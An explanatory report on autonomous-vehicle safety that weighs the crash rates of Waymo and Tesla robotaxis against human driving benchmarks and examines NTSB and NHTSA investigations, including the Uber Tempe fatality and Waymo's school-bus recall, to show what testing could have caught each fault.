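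The comparison with human drivers also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in two crashes involving two vehicles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% below the human rate, although the interval includes no difference. Three crashes involved cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. A low overall crash rate therefore doesn't show that the rate is low for every kind of road user.

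### Choosing the human benchmark

Road type is one of the easier differences to adjust for. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human data. But human drivers also use faster surface roads. About 20% of the human crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was above 45 mph, compared with none of Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes.

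No mileage data by speed limit were available, so nobody can calculate a separate rate for each kind of road. A comparison deliberately harsh on Waymo removes the 176,240 human crashes on roads above 45 mph but keeps all the miles people drove there. This lowers the human rate to 3.27, and Waymo's rate is still 61% lower than that.

Crash rates also depend on area, because dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used an urban area that includes Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. Waymo instead weights the human crash rate of each small area by the number of miles its cars drove there. It also divides the human count of injury crashes by 0.68 to account for the 32% that people do not report. The table compares the two human benchmarks for crashes with any injury, per million miles. The last column removes Waymo's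 adjustment for unreported crashes.

| City | IIHS study | Waymo | Waymo, without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS rate are almost the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high. The two cover different years, but most of this gap probably comes from the choice of area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. With the IIHS rate, adjusted for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 64%. Waymo's benchmark probably better represents the streets its cars use, but readers can't tell from the 90% figure alone how much it depends on that benchmark.

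The adjustment for unreported crashes has a smaller effect. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure for unreported injury crashes is a national estimate and that reporting may differ between cities.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating their average does not show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept this and add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on today's traffic. To calculate a rate for sober drivers, researchers would also need to know how many miles they drive, and those data are hard to obtain.

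If, hypothetically, impaired drivers covered 2% of the miles and had 15% of the crashes, everyone else would have a rate of 4.06 × 0.85 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 3.5. Waymo's rate would then be 64% lower instead of 68%. The effect would be larger for the most serious crashes if impaired drivers caused a larger share of them.

Waymo also cites a study that its researchers conducted with Swiss Re, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The similar results suggest that older cars account for little of the difference, but the study doesn't separate attentive drivers from the rest.

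Finally, a driverless car often has nobody inside who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 25 of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. The airbag figure is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the difference, though they may explain some of it.

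### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's public data hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which it gives as 55 fewer crashes. It does not state the number of such crashes in the summary, but the unrounded reduction of 94.82% makes it possible to work it out:

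Expected crashes = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58

Waymo's crashes = 58 − 55 = 3

One of the three crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco, with none elsewhere. The 95% interval for this count is 0.62 to 8.8 crashes, or 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. That is 85% to 99% fewer than the 58 crashes expected. The interval leaves out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three more crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 90%.

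The previous update, Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covered 220 million miles to March and reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, which again implies that three occurred. The percentage is slightly better in the later update because the count of such crashes did not rise over about 50 million more miles.

Waymo chose the measures, classified the crashes and calculated the benchmark for these results, although outsiders can download the data and repeat the work, and peer-reviewed papers describe the methods. The IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves and used a simpler benchmark, but they relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so only their analysis is independent. If the mileage were 10% too high, both sets of crash rates would be about 9% too low. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons.

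The two analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but from different rates. Teoh and colleagues compared 0.28 with 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo compares 0.67 with 3.77. Waymo counts every injury alleged in a federal report and raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. Each analysis tries to apply the same standard to Waymo's vehicles and human drivers. Combining Waymo's rate from one analysis with the human rate from the other would give a reduction of either 55% or 93%.

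A fleet's total crashes can rise while its crashes per mile fall. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, but the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data shows fewer crashes per million miles (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

The record also combines many software versions. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each to allow a clear comparison. Pooling the versions is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the service so far, but it cannot show that the latest version is as good as the average. More than 80% of the miles date from after 2024, so the oldest software has little influence on the result.

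### What the mileage shows about deaths

A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a fatality rate no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that distance, but the company does not publish a separate result for deaths and says it has not yet driven enough for such a result to be statistically significant. It counts fatal crashes as serious-injury crashes, but its summary does not show whether any of the three serious-injury crashes was fatal.

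In the IIHS data, human drivers on surface streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had none over that distance, the chance of a record at least that good at the human rate would be 0.25%. With one fatal crash it would be 1.8%, and with two it would be 6%.

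The mileage could now support a claim of fewer fatal crashes than this benchmark if Waymo had at most one. But the benchmark may be too high because it includes fast surface roads, where crashes are more likely to kill. If three fatal crashes were expected instead of six, even a record of zero would be barely convincing. The published data don't yet support a claim about deaths. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but fatal crashes may have a different mix of causes.

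Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it also excludes freeways. In November 2026, California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after some of them entered active construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not add to a crash rate even if the comparison included freeways. California's new rules may make such events easier to count. Covington notes that since July 2026, police officers can issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

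### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a human safety monitor in each car. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek found nine federal crash reports for July to November and took the fleet's mileage, about 500,000 miles, from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. That gives about one crash every 55,000 miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which suggests that the robotaxis crash nine times as often.

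The ratio changes with the human figure:

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Tesla's 18 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 9.0 times |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, whole US | 3.3 | 5.5 times |
| The same, Austin surface streets (IIHS study) | 3.5 | 5.2 times |
| Tesla's estimate of minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 4.4 | 4.1 times |
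| One crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported ones | 5.0 | 3.6 times |

The first row appears to use the wrong unit. Waymo explains that the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first makes any fleet look almost twice as bad.

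Tesla's count is hard to compare with any of these benchmarks. Its nine reports include collisions with an animal and with a fixed object in a parking lot, and a bump while reversing at 6 mph. Police statistics usually leave out crashes on private property, as did the IIHS researchers. If only 22% of Tesla's reports met the IIHS researchers' standard, as in their sample, Tesla would have about two crashes, or four per million miles, which is close to the human rate.

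But 22% is probably too low for Tesla. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold on 16 June 2025, before the first of the nine crashes, so companies no longer had to report many trivial crashes. Tesla has also redacted its descriptions so heavily that outsiders can't classify the crashes in the same way. And safety monitors may have prevented some crashes that the cars would have had on their own. The data therefore show neither that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nine times as often as people nor that they were as safe. Even if all nine crashes counted, the 95% interval for the crash rate would run from about 8 to 34 per million miles.

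Comparing the two companies' federal crash reports avoids some of these problems. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.45 per million miles, under older rules that included more minor contacts. Tesla's higher rate suggests that its early service did worse, but it is weak evidence for a ranking because it is based on nine crashes in one city and estimated mileage.

Later figures have not made the comparison much easier. In February, Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) raised the total to 14. Using an estimated 800,000 miles, Fortune (2026) calculated nearly the same crash rate as before, which was four or eight times the human rate, depending on the benchmark. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* reported that by November the federal data contained 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, with a median speed before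 the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. These speeds suggest that many of the crashes were minor, but they don't show how often the vehicles crashed per mile.

Crashes under remote control further complicate the count. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions after a remote operator had taken control. A passenger would reasonably blame the service for such a crash, but the learned driving system did not necessarily fail. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so outsiders cannot calculate how risky these interventions are.

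Tesla also reported in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" meant every police-reportable crash, having none over that distance would support only an upper limit of 3 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 7.9 crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate in the IIHS study.

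AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article its staff wrote using AI, reports that Tesla later claimed no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October. If correct, this would be stronger evidence, because it would put the upper limit on the injury-crash rate at just under one per million miles, below the human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study. But the robotaxis drive mostly at low speed in limited areas, so they need their own benchmark, just as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

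### Benchmark scores and other vehicles

To test whether a high NDS, PDMS or Driving Score predicts fewer crashes in service, researchers would need the scores and crash rates of several systems, measured in similar conditions. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for only one company, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. The federal data contain 50 possibly police-reportable crashes for the robotaxi company Cruise and ten for Zoox, but not the mileage needed to calculate their rates. California's new mileage reports may help if the state publishes them in enough detail. Researchers would also need benchmark scores for the software used on the road, but the planners in the earlier comparisons are mostly research systems.

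Comparing versions from a single company would be more practical. A company could record each version's simulated crash rate before release and later check whether the versions that did better in simulation also crashed less on the road. Waymo describes its crash record as a check on its release process after deployment, but its data hub does not list predictions and results for each version. The hub does cite one test in which Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Checking that result against the road record would require a separate count of fatal crashes and information about how each one began.

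Drones and boats need their own records. In the United States, the pilot of a small drone must report an accident that seriously injures someone or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. To turn such reports into a failure rate, researchers would also need to know the flight hours and whether the pilot or the software was in control. For an autonomous boat, they would need the distance it traveled or the time it operated under its own control, and preferably the number of encounters with other vessels, since a boat can operate in an empty bay for weeks without testing its collision avoidance.

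## What investigations of individual failures reveal

Investigators use a vehicle's logs, video and software to find out why a particular crash happened, which a crash rate cannot show. Testers can then check which of their existing measurements, if any, would have revealed the fault beforehand.

### A pedestrian who kept changing class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

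| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
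| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software mispredicted her path until the last moment. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's previous positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

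The lost positions were only part of the problem. When her classification briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

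Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software therefore had about 3.5 seconds after the first detection to predict the crossing in time for the car to stop.

A per-frame detection score would not count changes of class. Suppose a detector labels a pedestrian as a vehicle in 20 frames and as a bicycle in another 20. The class changes once if each label comes in one block, but 39 times if the labels alternate, and in that case software like Uber's would never build up a history of the pedestrian's movement. With the same boxes and confidence values, average precision is the same in both cases. A score that ignores class would count the pedestrian as found in all 40 frames. Tracking scores would reflect the problem only if the tracker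 also gave the pedestrian a new identity, and the Stability Index of Wang and colleagues has no separate term for class.

Counting how often each object's class changed would have exposed the instability. A more direct measurement is the error in predicted position two or three seconds ahead, calculated from the real tracker's output and only for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The average error over all road users could still be low, because most vehicles follow their lanes.

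Uber's operating record gave little warning of the fatal crash. Its test fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At the average US death rate for human drivers, about 0.006 deaths would be expected over that distance. In the previous year and a half, Uber's vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those records suggest mainly a risk of rear-end collisions. But operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so a test with a jaywalker would have been an obvious choice.

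### Three backups that did not work

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the system didn't alert her until it ended. If the collision was by then unavoidable, the software would only slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

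Without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the system could increase braking force only slowly. After the crash, Uber let the force build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

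The operator was the last backup, but she was streaming a video on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver could have braked fully as late as two seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

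An integration test in which the operator did nothing would have shown that the car could hit a pedestrian without braking hard. Uber could also have measured how often operators looked away by reviewing a random sample of recordings from the cameras it already had facing them. It usually checked these recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy.

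### Poles, gates and chains

Waymo's recall filings are much shorter than NTSB reports, but they describe faults in a driverless service. The first two recalls in this table involved collisions with fixed or nearly fixed objects.

| Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting poles within the road's boundaries | 672 | New software and map, in use by 6 June 2024 |
| Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | New software, in use by 26 December 2024 |
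| Driving on while a school bus was still displaying its stop signals | 3,067 | New software, in use by 17 November 2025 |

Waymo updated every affected car before filing each recall. It reported the defect in 100% of the recalled vehicles because all of them ran the faulty software. The number of vehicles recalled therefore mostly reflects the size of the fleet and is a poor measure of how serious each fault was.

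In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only when four conditions occurred together:

- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score"
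- the pole was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid

The filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimated how much harm a collision would do. If so, the system could have hit the pole even after detecting it correctly, which would count as a success on a detection benchmark.

Testing the conditions one at a time would not reveal the fault either. If each of the four conditions is present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and only the one with all four present leads to a collision. Engineers often save time by choosing tests that cover every pair of conditions, but five tests can do that without including this combination. A closed-loop test of all 16 would have exposed the fault, but only if somebody had already identified the four conditions.

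NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 gate and chain collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes them either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded. Many were probably not police-reportable, so a crash rate that counts only police-reportable crashes could miss them. A better measurement would be the share of gates and chains that the car stops for or avoids, with separate results for detection and response.

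Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but the filing includes no collision rate from before or after the update. The last of the 16 happened while Waymo was still installing it, and the filing does not specify which version that car was running.

### Passing stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on too early.

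Waymo's software had a feature that moved the car on if it was holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. Cars began driving away from school buses too early only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus, so the feature moved the car on.

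The new predictions may well have been more accurate on average, so a prediction score could have risen with this release. A better test would have been to replay recorded school-bus stops through the old and new versions of the complete software and count the negative flips, which are the stops where the old version waited and the new one moved off early.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions, so the violations added nothing to its crash rate. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). That figure doesn't count violations that injure no one, so it could be correct even if Waymo's cars often passed stopped school buses.

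Dividing the citations by miles would also make the problem look small. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Twelve citations over seven weeks is less than one per million miles. A more useful measure is:

Violation rate = early departures ÷ stopped school buses encountered

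The filing does not give the number of stopped buses the cars met, so the violation rate is unknown. Twelve violations would be 1% of 1,200 encounters but 10% of 120. The number of violations is also uncertain, since school officials counted 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta, and their totals may include violations with other causes.

The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

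Here the fault was at least partly in the interaction between the software and a person. A test with a simulated worker who always answers correctly would have missed it. Testers need to measure how often the car requests help, how often the answer is wrong, and whether the car acts on an answer that contradicts its own sensors. If cars requested help with one stopped bus in 20 and workers gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, acting on those answers would cause one violation per 2,000 buses, even if the software were otherwise perfect.

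In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices or records it.

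### A child between parked and queuing cars

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had got out of the last car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. These findings are preliminary, and NTSB has not determined the cause.

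Waymo says its car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Thubron reports both figures in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, but NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed.

If Waymo's figures are right, the car probably braked earlier or harder than most people would have. But the comparison appears to start the human driver at the same 17 mph, so it doesn't test whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. NHTSA notes that the incident happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

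A small difference in speed could have mattered. With the same braking over the same distance, the highest speed from which the car could have stopped before the point of contact is:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

At 15 mph, the vehicle would have stopped in time. This shows why evaluators should measure the speed a planner chooses near places where someone could be hidden, since a detection score covers the child only once she is visible to the sensors. It doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast, because a driver can always avoid more collisions by going slower. A track test with a dummy emerging between parked cars could measure both the approach speed and the braking, and engineers could compare both with those of careful human drivers.

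### Which failures get investigated

These cases show how particular faults led to particular failures, but not how often such failures happen, because investigators do not choose cases at random. A death usually leads to an investigation, while a near miss caused by the same fault may leave no public record. If one fault causes 1,000 near misses and another causes a single fatal crash, investigators will probably examine only the second, even though the first could easily kill someone in the next 1,000 cases.

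Publicity also affects which failures get investigated. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report, and an Atlanta television station had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. Some school buses also have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Most crosswalks have no such cameras, so a car that failed to give way there just as often would probably receive far fewer citations.

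The number of recalls a company files is no better a measure of reliability. A larger fleet encounters more unusual situations, and a company that monitors its cars closely will find more of its own faults. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault while analysing a rise in such events, and a company without that monitoring might not have filed a recall.

### From a case to a regression test

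Developers can turn each failure into a regression test. They rebuild the scene from the logs, confirm that the old software fails, check that the corrected version passes, and repeat the test before every later release. In a simulation of this kind that Uber ran after the Tempe crash, the updated software classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 m, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her.

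A single replay of a crash covers only one set of movements, and other movements could give a different result. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed in the Tempe crash, using 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

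Passing a handful of known cases is weak evidence about new ones. If Waymo's corrected software passed all 12 of the school-bus encounters that led to citations, the formula from the doorway test would give 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least about 78%. Even this assumes that the 12 were a random sample of encounters with stopped buses, but the developers already knew about them and may have used them to design the correction.

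A regression test can also be too narrow because it targets the original cause. A test for the conflict between prediction and the priority-vehicle feature could pass even if a remote worker's wrong answer still sent the car past the bus. Testers would cover more causes by including remote workers and checking the requirement itself, that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals.

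Other faults have little in common with the earlier cases. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers another 3,871 vehicles. Software that passed every test based on the pole, gate and school-bus recalls could still have had both faults.
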